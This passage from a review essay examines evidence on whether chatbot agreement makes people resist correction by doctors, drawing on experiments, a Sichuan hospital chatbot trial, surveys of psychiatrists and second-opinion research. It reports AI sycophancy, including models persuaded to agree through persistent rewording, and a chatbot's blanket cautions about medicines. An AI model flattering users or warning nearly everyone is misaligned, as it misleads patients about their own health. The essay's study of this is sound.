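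Using an AI assistant may not teach people whether it is helpful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who received feedback after each conversation came to rely on helpful and unhelpful assistants to different degrees. Without feedback, repeated conversations did not systematically change how often the assistant persuaded participants. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was right to leave her job will rarely get such feedback.

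Combining the two steps gives a rough guess at the size of the effect. In the number game, confidence rose by 5.4 to 9.5 points after agreement. If a rise of this size reduced persuasion at the rate found in the experiment without feedback, a person's 50% chance of accepting a correction would drop to between 44% and 46%.

This estimate could easily be too high, because the rate includes resistance from people who had good reason to be confident. It could also be too low for someone who has spent weeks discussing her illness with an agreeable chatbot. But if a drop from 50% to 44% is about right, a simple experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most experiments on this question have been far smaller.

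### A human who disagreed after the chatbot

No published experiment seems to randomly assign AI agreement and then measure how much people revise their judgement when a human tells them they are wrong. Song and colleagues came closest. Their design suits the question better than a summary of their results suggests, because participants discussed the topic with a research assistant instructed to disagree with every one of them.

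The participants, all students, first spent about five minutes with their group's chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, discussing whether economic growth helps protect the environment. They then saw a message that they were about to talk to a real person. The research assistant argued against them from a script for about ten minutes, while gradually working towards a consensus.

| Chatbot | Changed their stance after the chatbot | Replies to the human that expressed agreement | Replies to the human that expressed disagreement |
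|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with them | 33% | 49% | 12% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Disagreed with them | 59% | 31% | 14% |

People who had used the agreeing chatbot therefore responded in an agreeable tone to someone who was arguing against them, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they openly disagreed. This is the only experimental evidence so far on how people treat a dissenting human after a chatbot has validated them, and it goes against the hardening view.

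This evidence is weak, however. Someone who says "you make a good point" may be conceding the argument or just being polite, and people who had spent five minutes hearing "I completely agree with you" may have picked up the habit. Song and colleagues expected participants to copy the chatbot's style to some extent. Their statistical test also treats 502 replies, about six from each participant, as if each came from a different person, which makes the difference in tone look more certain than it is.

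Song and colleagues recorded changes of stance before the human discussion began, so these changes don't show how people responded to the human. Of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything, 33% changed their stance, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot disagreed, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some people in the first group may have changed their stance simply because they spent five minutes thinking about the topic.

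By design, every participant then continued the discussion with the research assistant until the two agreed. If Song and colleagues had afterward asked participants in private whether they still held their original opinion, the study would have included a small, direct test of whether a chatbot's agreement makes people harder to correct.

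## Whether patients who consulted AI or the internet resist their doctors

Patients often look up their symptoms, form an idea of what is wrong and then hear a doctor's opinion, a sequence that the laboratory experiments leave out. The best evidence on how they respond comes from an experiment with web pages and a large trial of a chatbot in a Chinese hospital. Neither was designed to study validation, but in both, participants heard the doctor's opinion after using the web pages or chatbot.

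### Parents who saw a web page first

*Paging Dr. Google* (2019) reports an experiment from before chatbots could usefully discuss symptoms. The researchers asked 1,374 parents to imagine a child who had had a rash and a worsening fever for three days. Some parents saw screenshots of search results suggesting scarlet fever, an infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. Others saw results suggesting Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that also causes fever and a rash. A control group saw no results. All the parents then read that the doctor had diagnosed scarlet fever.

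The percentages below come from *Internet Health Information Can Reduce Parents’ Trust in Doctors’ Diagnoses* (2017), a Pediatric Academic Societies press release about an early presentation of the study.

| What parents saw before the diagnosis | Trusted the doctor | Likely to seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that matched it | 90.5% | 21.4% |
| No pages | 81.0% | 42.0% |
| Pages that contradicted it | 61.3% | 64.2% |

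Pages that contradicted the doctor's view lowered trust by about 20 points, while pages that supported it raised trust by only about 10. But 81% of parents trusted the doctor without seeing any pages, so trust had little room to rise. The two effects are similar when measured in odds, since supporting pages multiplied the odds of trusting the doctor by 2.2 and contradicting pages divided them by 2.7. The effects on wanting a second opinion were also about equal, at 21 and 22 points. Reading up beforehand can therefore strengthen a doctor's position about as much as it weakens it. This fits Ding and Wang's finding that patients trusted doctors more when the AI's answer had been consistent with the doctor's.

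The parents who lost trust had weak grounds for doing so. The screenshots listed only selected symptoms, and fever and a rash fit both diseases, so the pages gave almost no reason to prefer Kawasaki disease to the doctor's diagnosis. A paediatrician can also be expected to know about Kawasaki disease. But many parents would never have heard of it, and it needs prompt treatment, so asking the doctor how she had ruled it out would have been sensible. Ruth Milanaik, who led the study, recommends that paediatricians explain why they rejected other diagnoses. The researchers did not test whether this would have restored the parents' trust.

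The experiment also differs from validation because the parents had not settled on a diagnosis before they saw the pages, which gave them an idea rather than endorsing one they already had. Milanaik objected in 2017 that the internet cannot "reason and think", but a current chatbot can ask how long the fever has lasted and explain why one disease fits better than another. A chatbot's disagreement with a doctor therefore deserves more weight than a conflicting screenshot of search results, and people probably give it more.

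### A chatbot before the appointment

*Directional AI Advice*, by Chen and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment with real patients. It ran from June 2 to July 3, 2025, at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The hospital serves a mostly rural population, and 44% of the patients in the trial were farmers. These patients have few places to take their questions, because patients in China book specialists directly, without going through a family doctor, and an average appointment at this hospital lasts about nine minutes.

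Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. They then randomised patients who booked online with an exposed doctor to receive or not receive a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never received a link. The trial covered 17,676 completed visits, 5,828 of them by patients who received a link.

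Comparing patients of the same doctor with and without a link shows how the offer of a chatbot affects a visit. The trial also compared patients without a link across the two groups of doctors, and found that doctors did not begin to treat everyone differently after meeting patients who had used AI. Any difference between the groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended.

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17%). Younger people, men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors were more likely to try it. More than four in five conversations consisted of one question and one answer.

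| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

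The effects on prescriptions and tests are statistically solid, while the one on return visits is borderline. The last column needs more caution because it in effect divides each difference by the 17% of patients who took up the offer, which assumes the offer had no effect on the other 83%. A fall of 27 points is surprisingly large for what was usually one exchange with a chatbot. If the hospital's messages about the chatbot also made some non-users think harder about their visit, the effect on users was smaller than the column shows.

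### The doctors changed their advice

A fall in prescriptions doesn't necessarily mean that patients resisted their doctors, because doctors write the prescriptions. After the trial, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors whether the medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful. Among doctors who called it "very helpful", the offer of a chatbot lowered the share of visits with a prescription by about 10 percentage points and raised the share with a test by about 9. Among the other doctors, the share with a prescription fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. The chatbot seems to have affected care mainly by changing what patients asked for, and receptive doctors agreed to it.

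Doctors might also have ordered more tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed likely to complain. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it is less likely because the increase came mostly from doctors who welcomed patients' input.

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward a fixed recommendation, but in a consultation the patient can change the recommendation. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she is worried about taking an antibiotic, and the doctor decides that she can do without it. If she follows that advice, she will count as fully compliant. Had she not mentioned her worry, the doctor might have prescribed the antibiotic and she might not have taken it. A chatbot that raises such a worry can therefore change how much influence a doctor has without making the patient disobey.

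### Whether patients followed the advice they got

The trial also produced evidence on compliance itself, and the pieces do not agree.

| Evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who intended to "fully comply" | Survey with 2,247 responses | 84.5% with a link, about 90% without |
| Doctors who called their patients "very compliant" | Survey of 171 doctors | 5.7 points lower among exposed doctors |
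| Prescribed medicines bought | Hospital records | No significant difference |
| Ordered tests completed | Hospital records | No significant difference |

Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with a link answered less often (11%) than those without (13.5%), so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the chatbot. Adjusting for the doctor and the patient's characteristics shrinks the gap in intended compliance to 4.1 points, and the margin of error around that estimate extends from less than half a point to almost 8 points.

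Even a 4.1-point fall in intention to comply implies a fall of about 24 points among chatbot users, if 17% of respondents with a link had used the chatbot and only they changed their minds. Users may have been much more likely than other patients to answer the survey, which would make the fall among users smaller. Otherwise, the figure is hard to believe given the hospital's records.

The doctors' ratings are even weaker evidence. The published percentages imply that 109 exposed and 62 unexposed doctors answered, so the 5.7-point gap represents the answers of about six doctors. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 9. The doctors were also rating their patients in general, and exposed doctors met a chatbot user in only about one visit in twelve, so those few patients would have had to make a strong impression to change the overall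 rating. Chen and colleagues describe the doctors' survey as exploratory, and they found only a marginally significant link between lower compliance ratings and the share of a doctor's patients who had used the chatbot.

The hospital records cover far more people and don't depend on anyone's impressions. Each group had about 5,000 visits that ended with a prescription, enough to reveal a 4-point fall in purchases, but no such fall appeared. Patients with a link were also just as likely to turn up for their appointments, so the chatbot did not replace the doctor.

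The purchase records don't settle the matter, because patients can buy a medicine without taking it. The records also include only people who received a prescription, and the chatbot changed who received one. If the patients who most disliked the idea of a medicine talked their doctors out of prescribing it, only the willing patients would be left in the comparison. Purchases could then look normal even though the chatbot had made some people more reluctant.

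Patients with a link were also slightly less satisfied (83.3% were "very satisfied", against about 86%) and less likely to say that communication had gone "very smoothly". Exposed doctors, however, tended to report that patients described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, though these differences are as imprecise as the one in compliance. Perhaps patients who had read an unhurried explanation from a chatbot expected more from nine minutes with a doctor. Doctors may also have been less polite to them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Currie and others, in which Chinese doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to simulated patients who showed some medical knowledge, but were also less courteous to them.

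In Tao and colleagues' trial of the chatbot PreA, patients who had used it found their doctors more attentive. PreA sent the doctor a report before the visit, whereas in the Sichuan trial only the patient saw the conversation. Both trials took place in Chinese hospitals, so their results may differ because PreA served both doctor and patient, while the Sichuan chatbot served only the patient.

### Cautious advice is not agreement

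The trial tested prior AI advice rather than AI validation, because it randomly assigned which patients received a link but not whether the chatbot agreed with them. Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what might be causing them. Chen and colleagues did not record whether those patients already had a theory or whether the chatbot endorsed it.

Chen and colleagues did record what the chatbot advised, and it cautioned patients about medicines far more often than about diagnostic tests. It attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to legal risk, since a developer can face blame for recommending a harmful drug but hardly ever for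 recommending an unnecessary blood test.

The chatbot brought up ordinary medicines in 58.9% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 11.4% of their messages, so very little of this was repetition of what patients had said. It also told users that it was no substitute for a doctor and that they should follow their doctor's recommendations. If patients' intention to comply really did fall, it fell despite that instruction.

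A different chatbot could have had different effects. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models mentioned tests, they recommended them without a caution 92% to 99% of the time. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%. Patients who used a model at the upper end might have asked for more drugs rather than fewer. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use AI, describes a similar scenario, in which people arrive with a diagnosis from ChatGPT and demand lithium or Adderall by name.

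So the trial can't confirm or refute the hardening view, but it does show that a brief conversation with a chatbot can affect what happens in a doctor's office the next day. In the laboratory studies, researchers could only assume this. The trial also suggests that the content of the AI's advice can matter without any flattery, as in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where one-sided facts had a larger effect than warmth.

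### When an AI comments on the doctor

*When AI Disagrees*, the experiment with a simulated doctor and a second AI, had the second AI speak after the doctor instead of before. The second AI's agreement helped the doctor and its disagreement hurt the doctor, but only among participants who found the doctor human-like. According to Penn State, more than half of the 135 participants did.

This is good evidence that an AI's verdict can change how people see a doctor's advice, but we can learn little from it about whether they resist that advice. The researchers measured trust and other perceptions, and nobody had to start or refuse a treatment. The groups were also small, because the 135 participants were split by the AI's verdict and by how human the doctor seemed.

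Agreement from an AI does not always help a doctor. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read an online profile saying that a doctor's diagnoses agreed with either AI systems or human experts 90% of the time. Neither statement significantly changed how credible the doctor seemed or whether people wanted an appointment. People with little or moderate trust in machines' accuracy thought less of a doctor who agreed with the AI. The two experiments are compatible, because people find a general statistic about a stranger much less reassuring than support for advice they have just received. Readers also learn from a 90% agreement rate that the AI and the doctor disagree about one patient in ten.

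Cheng Chen of Oregon State University, the first author of *When AI Disagrees*, suggests that a doctor could convey an AI's disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of the doctor's tools has highlighted a few points to explore. This might protect trust, but the patient would not learn that a system had disagreed with her doctor, which she could reasonably want to know. It would be better to explain why the AI might be wrong, as Chen's co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests. For example, the AI may have learned from data on mostly white, Western patients when this patient is neither. This explanation gives her a reason to discount the AI's opinion instead of just asking her to prefer the doctor's. No experiment has tested either suggestion yet.

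### What doctors see

Doctors' reports cover some of what the trials leave out, especially open conflicts. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers collected from 311 South Korean psychiatrists in late 2025. The psychiatrists described patients who compared their advice with a chatbot's or asked for drugs that a chatbot had recommended. Some found that patients trusted them more when the chatbot had reached the same conclusion, while others found that the chatbot undermined their diagnosis, the patient's adherence to treatment or the relationship as a whole.

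One answer describes something close to a case of false confirmation. A patient described their symptoms to ChatGPT and received a diagnosis, then heard a different one from their psychiatrist. The patient was angry, no longer trusted that psychiatrist, and went to another. The second psychiatrist said that the first had been right, and that ChatGPT was wrong because the patient had told it only about the symptoms they acknowledged.

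The chatbot in this case may have given a sensible answer to a one-sided account, so even a chatbot that isn't sycophantic could leave someone falsely confident. The result is much the same as in Batista and Griffiths's analysis, where the AI, rather than the patient, selects evidence to suit the user. This is a particular danger in psychiatry, where patients may not recognise some of their own symptoms and a doctor can notice what they leave out.

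Other patients used chatbots in ways that made the psychiatrist's work easier. One asked ChatGPT to help put emotions into words instead of offering comfort, and the patient's symptoms improved. Another discussed concerns with an AI between visits, brought a summary to the clinic and asked what the psychiatrist thought of it. That patient treated the AI's answer as a draft for the doctor to correct, almost the opposite of what the angry patient did.

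Such reports cannot establish that chatbot use makes patients resist treatment. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. If so, the illness may cause both the heavy chatbot use and the resistance, and the two would occur together even if the chatbot had no effect. The answers were also short, some described events second-hand, and Kim and colleagues had no access to the chatbot conversations. Psychiatrists also have an obvious interest in being right when patients disagree with them.

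*Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 doctors in Saudi Arabia, of whom 262 had recently met a patient who used AI for health information. Of those 262, 79.4% said the consultations took longer and 65.7% said such consultations made clinical decisions harder. About three-quarters discussed the AI's information with the patient. In the full sample, 40.5% thought AI tools had a good influence on the relationship with patients and 29.2% disagreed.

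The survey had no question about whether patients rejected the doctor's advice. A decision may be harder because the patient is clinging to a wrong idea or because she has raised a possibility the doctor has to take seriously. The doctors were volunteers who received the survey through social media and colleagues, so the percentages may not represent Saudi doctors in general.

Patients mostly remember their doctors responding well when they bring up information from AI. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor, 58.2% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, and only 8.4% as dismissive or defensive. The true level of tension is probably somewhat higher, because people who expected a bad reaction may have kept quiet about the AI. In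 the Sichuan trial, though, 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about it, far more than Ding and Wang's interviews would suggest.

### Whether lower compliance harmed patients

If the chatbot in Sichuan did make patients somewhat less willing to follow their doctors' instructions, whether this was bad for them depends on what those instructions were. There are good reasons to think that Chinese hospitals prescribe too much. Between 2014 and 2019, drugs made up roughly 70% of outpatient spending in China's public hospitals. Researchers have documented antibiotic overuse in China in several studies, and this overuse contributes to resistant infections that harm other people too. The evidence on the benefits and side effects of traditional Chinese medicine is less standardised than the evidence on other drugs.

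The effects are consistent with patients avoiding unnecessary prescriptions. Among doctors who had prescribed more traditional Chinese medicine than was typical for their department before the trial, offering patients a chatbot lowered these prescriptions by about 2.8 points. Among the other doctors, it lowered them by about half a point, which could be chance. For antibiotics, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.3 points. If heavy prescribers write more unnecessary prescriptions, the chatbot had its effect where there were more of them to avoid. Heavy prescribers may instead see sicker patients, although comparing doctors within a department makes this less likely.

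Nobody checked which of the missing prescriptions the patients had needed, and the answer could easily change the conclusion. If going without a necessary medicine does four times as much harm as going without an unnecessary one does good, patients as a group benefit only if more than 80% of the medicines they avoid are unnecessary. This could be true where overprescribing is common and most illnesses are minor, but it almost certainly isn't true for a cancer drug.

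The chatbot's warnings were a poor guide to which medicines were necessary. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. If half of those mentions concerned people who needed an antibiotic, it must have cautioned at least 75% of those people. A caution would then be at most about 1.3 times as likely when the antibiotic was unnecessary as when it was needed, which is hardly any evidence that it was unnecessary. Patients can learn little about their own case from an AI that warns nearly everyone, just as they can learn little from one that agrees with nearly everyone. Many of the warnings were also about taking drugs without a doctor, so a patient who used one of these to refuse a doctor's prescription had misunderstood it.

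People with access to real expertise also comply less. Chen and colleagues cite 2022 research by Finkelstein and others that found lower adherence among patients with a medical professional in the family. This is probably because some of them skip treatments they know they can do without. Lower compliance therefore isn't evidence of harm unless we know something about the treatments people declined.

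The trial's short-term results show no sign of harm. Patients with a link were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, and their total medical costs were unchanged. But some may have gone to a different hospital because they were unhappy, and patients with a link were, if anything, less satisfied. The added tests cost money and may have found nothing. Averages over thousands of outpatient visits also would not reveal whether one patient in 5,000 had refused a treatment as important as Joe Riley's.

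It also matters how a patient resists. If she tells her doctor that a chatbot has made her doubt a prescription, the doctor can withdraw it if it is unnecessary or defend it if it isn't, using judgement that the chatbot's blanket warnings lacked. If she says nothing and doesn't take the pills, nobody can correct her. In Sichuan, prescriptions fell, purchases did not change and the rate of disclosure was high, which suggests that most of the chatbot's effect came through patients talking to their doctors. A trial that begins when someone books an appointment is likely to miss patients who avoid the conversation altogether or who go from doctor to doctor until one agrees with them.

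## Whether people seek agreement and avoid those who might object

Joe Riley was wary of medicine long before he asked Perplexity a question, and his son thinks he might have found another reason to refuse treatment without it. His case suggests another explanation for much of the evidence on chatbots and correction. People who already resist their doctors may seek agreement from an AI, so the AI's agreement may not be what makes them resist.

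An invented example shows how much the rival explanation could account for. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are wary of doctors and refuse a recommended treatment 40% of the time, while the other 800 refuse it 5% of the time. An agreeable chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 60% of the wary patients use it and 20% of the others do.

| | Wary patients | Other patients | Refusals | Share who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
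| Used the chatbot | 120 | 160 | 56 | 20% |
| Did not use it | 80 | 640 | 64 | 9% |

A survey would find that chatbot users refuse treatment more than twice as often as non-users. Researchers could remove the difference by adjusting for wariness, but only if they had measured wariness before anyone used the chatbot. Uneven take-up of the chatbot in the Sichuan trial by Chen and colleagues showed that real users differ from non-users.

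Both explanations can be true of the same person. A slightly wary patient may look for agreement, find it and become much more wary. Even if an AI's agreement never changed anyone's mind, chatbots could still matter by making agreement easier to find.

### Asking until someone agrees

Opinion-shopping means asking one advisor after another until one gives the answer the person wants. At first, it can look exactly like seeking an honest second opinion. A patient who sees a second doctor may want to find out who is right, or may want the answer the first doctor didn't give. The difference shows when the second doctor also objects and the opinion-shopper goes to a third.

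Suppose a woman is wrong about her illness, and each doctor she might ask has a 0.2 probability of endorsing her view. If she sees one doctor, she has a 20% chance of hearing that she is right. If she is prepared to see up to five, and their judgements are independent, the probability that at least one endorses her view is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If each doctor rejects a patient's wrong idea 80% of the time, about two in three patients who keep looking for agreement would find a doctor who supports the idea within five appointments. Patients would average 3.4 appointments, including those who give up after five.

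A patient's family may hear only that she has found a doctor who agrees with her. How much this should persuade them depends on how many doctors she was willing to ask. Suppose each doctor independently endorses 80% of patients who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. If she would have asked only one, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability that she is right from 50% to 80%. If she would have asked up to five, she would almost certainly have found a supporter if she was right. But a patient who is wrong also has a 67% chance of finding one among five doctors, so the ratio is only about 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

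The woman knows more than her family does. If four doctors objected before the fifth agreed, she should divide her odds by four for each objection and multiply them by four for the agreement, which leaves her less than 2% sure. It would be a mistake to forget the four who objected, but asking five doctors isn't a mistake in itself, since someone who counts all five answers learns more than someone who stops at one.

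Real doctors often share errors, because they read the same scans and trained on the same textbooks. If all five made the same mistakes, they would all give the same opinion, and her chance of finding support would stay at 20%. Shared errors make opinion-shopping harder, but they also make a second opinion less informative for someone who seeks it honestly.

### Asking one chatbot in new words

Someone can also put the same idea to one chatbot five times in different words. If each wording had a 20% chance of getting the chatbot to agree, the chance of at least one agreement would be 67% if the answers were independent. Because the answers come from the same model, they are not independent, and the chance would be between 20% and 67%.

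But she can learn from each refusal. If the chatbot objects because of a normal blood test, she can leave the blood test out next time. Suppose her chance of agreement rises from 0.2 on the first attempt to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the next four. If the attempts are independent, she has a 93% chance of at least one success. These numbers are invented, but Manoranjan and colleagues' simulated patients often got models to agree through persistence alone.

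Asking a chatbot again is also easy. She can have five chats in a few minutes, whereas seeing five doctors takes weeks, and the fifth may ask what the other four said. If she starts each chat afresh, a chatbot without memory of earlier chats has no record of the objections. She may not even think of this as opinion-shopping, because people also sensibly reword a question when a chatbot has misunderstood them.

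### Why patients ask a second doctor

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications on second opinions among people with cancer. The table gives the range of answers across the studies that asked about each reason for seeking one.

| Reason for seeking a second opinion | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of, or reassurance about, the diagnosis or treatment | 49–81% |
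| Access to the "best doctor" or another expert's view | 46–70% |
| More information | 24–75% |
| Poor relationship with the first doctor, or lack of trust | 10–24% |

The most common reason, wanting reassurance, is ambiguous. A patient may be opinion-shopping if she wants to hear that she doesn't need surgery, but hardly if she wants to hear that her doctor is right. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies across medicine, reports clearer signs that some patients hope for a particular answer. In one neurology clinic, 59% of patients hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% had come because their first doctor said that nothing could be done or that the outlook was poor.

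Motive and need are hard to separate in these eye patients. People with the worst news most want to hear something else, but they also have the most to gain if the first doctor has made a mistake. All 33 studies were observational and had no control patients, so they can't show whether patients would have sought another opinion after equally doubtful but more welcome advice.

There is some experimental evidence that information can make people want a second opinion. In *Paging Dr. Google*, parents randomly assigned to see web pages that contradicted the doctor were more likely to want one.

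### How often the second doctor disagrees

Patients are often right to seek a second opinion. In the studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed, second opinions confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. In one American programme, they clarified it in a further 17%. For cancer, Jahanzeb reports disagreement rates of 5% to 69%, mostly because researchers define disagreement so differently. Doctors tend to disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. Among 188 Dutch patients with lung cancer, the second opinion differed on the diagnosis for 9% and on treatment for 37%.

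Greenfield and colleagues say that disagreements could have had a major effect on patients in up to 58% of cases. This figure comes from the lung cancer study and is a share of the 91 disagreements, not of the patients. Jahanzeb puts the share of cases at 28%. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, about a third of first consultations did not follow treatment guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57% of cases.

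But a second opinion isn't always better than the first. When American men with prostate cancer got second opinions, the share of urologists' recommendations that favoured surgery rose from 71% to 91%, even though some of the men had low-risk disease.

Second opinions are also less independent than patients may assume. Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they avoided mentioning minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions* cites a survey of 332 Israeli doctors in which other doctors' opinions influenced second opinions in some cases but not others. Agreement between two doctors is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if neither had known what the other thought.

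### Patients nearly always follow the second opinion

In a 2011 telephone survey in Israel, Shmueli, Davidovitch and colleagues (2017, *Seeking a second medical opinion*) interviewed 344 people who had consulted a second specialist in the past year. Of the 305 who answered the question, 56% said the two specialists had differed on the diagnosis or treatment. Only 177 people said which opinion they chose, and 161 of them (91%) chose the second.

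If these patients had followed the more accurate opinion, the second specialist would have had to be right about ten times as often as the first. That is hard to believe, especially since a third of the 344 had chosen the second specialist on the advice of a friend or relative. We would expect this result if many people stop asking once they hear something they like.

Even if people searched honestly, a large majority could prefer the second opinion. People seldom ask for another opinion when the first treatment has worked. In this survey, ineffective earlier treatment made up 15% of the reasons people gave, and wanting a specialist in their condition made up 19%. These patients had good reason to prefer the second specialist, who may also have had more test results or explained things better.

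A more useful study would record which answer patients were hoping for. If they followed unwelcome second opinions as readily as welcome ones, opinion-shopping could not explain much of the 91%. The closest evidence is a 1987 American study of heart bypass surgery, which Shmueli and colleagues cite as showing that patients tend to follow second opinions that recommend avoiding surgery. But most people would rather not have an operation, and the second opinions may also have been correct, so this study also leaves unclear whether patients followed the advice because they wanted to avoid surgery or because they didn't need it.

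### Patients who go from doctor to doctor

"Doctor shopping" is researchers' term for seeing many doctors, which might seem to be the clearest case of opinion-shopping. They define it so differently that estimates of how common it is are barely comparable. *Doctor Shopping* (Sansone and Sansone, 2012) found rates from 6.3% of patients with respiratory infections in Taiwan to 56% at a family clinic in Malaysia. *Characteristics of Doctor-Shoppers* (2019), a review of 43 papers, gives a range of 0.5% to 25%.

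Most of the reasons in these reviews have little to do with wanting agreement. Sansone and Sansone list long waits, inconvenient hours, persistent symptoms, attempts to obtain drugs, and disbelief in the diagnosis. Only the last comes close to rejecting a correction, and the patient may be right. In the Hong Kong interview study *Seeing a doctor is just like having a date*, one participant went to the nearest doctor and found a new one after changing jobs.

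Large databases of prescriptions or insurance claims don't record motives, so researchers have to infer them. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, analysed 146 million American opioid prescriptions and identified an extreme group, 0.7% of buyers, who averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers in a year. Many of them were presumably after the drugs. But if a patient saw three doctors about a persistent cough, researchers couldn't infer the motive in the same way.

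Some patients may change doctors to avoid criticism. Pharmacy Times' *Obese Patients More Likely to Doctor Shop* reports that, in a study of insurance claims, obese patients were 52% more likely than patients of normal weight to see five or more primary care doctors in two years. Kimberly Gudzune, who led the study, believes that many overweight patients feel criticised and leave to find someone else. If so, they may be avoiding doctors who are right about their weight, or doctors who blame every symptom on it. Insurance claims can't show which kind of doctor the patients left, or whether they felt criticised at all.

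### Second opinions as a check on the expert

Economists study second opinions in markets where the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. A patient or car owner often can't tell, even afterwards, whether the treatment or repair was necessary. An expert can therefore profit by selling more than the customer needs, though the possibility of a second opinion might discourage this.

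In an experiment, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016, *Second opinions in markets for expert services*) found that experts overtreated clients significantly less when clients could pay for a second opinion. Making second opinions cheaper led clients to seek more of them but did not reduce overtreatment further. The market became more efficient overall only when second opinions were cheaper, because otherwise the cost of searching used up the savings from reduced overtreatment.

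This is a reason to tolerate some resistance to experts. A patient who questions an expensive recommendation may also protect other patients, because doctors who expect questions have less reason to oversell. But Mimra and colleagues' result also suggests that the benefit doesn't keep growing as opinions get cheaper, and a chatbot's opinion costs almost nothing.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. In an experiment with computer repair shops, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020, *On the value of second opinions*) found that telling a shop another expert's opinion neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. A shop may reasonably doubt a rival's diagnosis, as a doctor may doubt a chatbot's.

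The theory is also less clear when honest experts can make mistakes. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) presents a model in which more frequent fraudulent recommendations of major treatment can sometimes offset better diagnosis. A client who hears two different diagnoses can't tell whether one expert was dishonest or mistaken. None of these studies covers clients who want a particular diagnosis for reasons other than its price.

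### A doctor in the family

People with a doctor in the family can easily get a second opinion. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records on 5.9 million people to measure how often they followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs. People who were doctors, or had a partner, parent or child who was one, followed the guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for otherwise similar people.

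Much of this 3.8-percentage-point gap comes from the doctors, who were 8.4 points less likely to follow the guidelines. The gap for their relatives was 1.8 points when doctors were excluded from the sample, and it shrank to 0.9 points when the researchers also counted nurses and pharmacists as experts. For most people, then, having a medical professional in the family is associated with only slightly lower adherence.

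Selection is less of a problem here than with chatbots because people don't choose their parents. Finkelstein and colleagues tested several rival explanations for the gap in adherence. Wealthier people tend to follow guidelines more, so doctors' high incomes should have made them more adherent, not less. Adjusting for five major illnesses made little difference. Greater comfort with drugs can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was similar for guidelines that recommend taking a drug and those that recommend avoiding one.

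That last result also means that these families sometimes took drugs that the guidelines advised against, rather than only skipping unnecessary ones. Someone had to prescribe those drugs. The study measures departures from guidelines, and a patient can depart from one with her own doctor's full agreement, so the study is only indirect evidence about resistance to a doctor's correction.

The gap was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. The guidelines recommend starting with a narrower drug, partly to protect the public from resistant bacteria, but a relative may care more about the patient recovering quickly. A chatbot that takes its user's side could have a similar effect. The gap was also larger for guidelines with weaker clinical support, so some of these families may have had good reasons to ignore them. But Finkelstein and colleagues cite other research in which patients had worse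 outcomes when their doctors departed from prescribing guidelines. The relatives may have been well informed, overconfident or both.

### Feeling that one has talked enough

The best evidence on whether AI agreement draws people away from those who might object is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and colleagues. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans in total. In the first two, people looked to friends and family far more than to AI for understanding and validation, but a sycophantic AI supplied both better than a neutral one.

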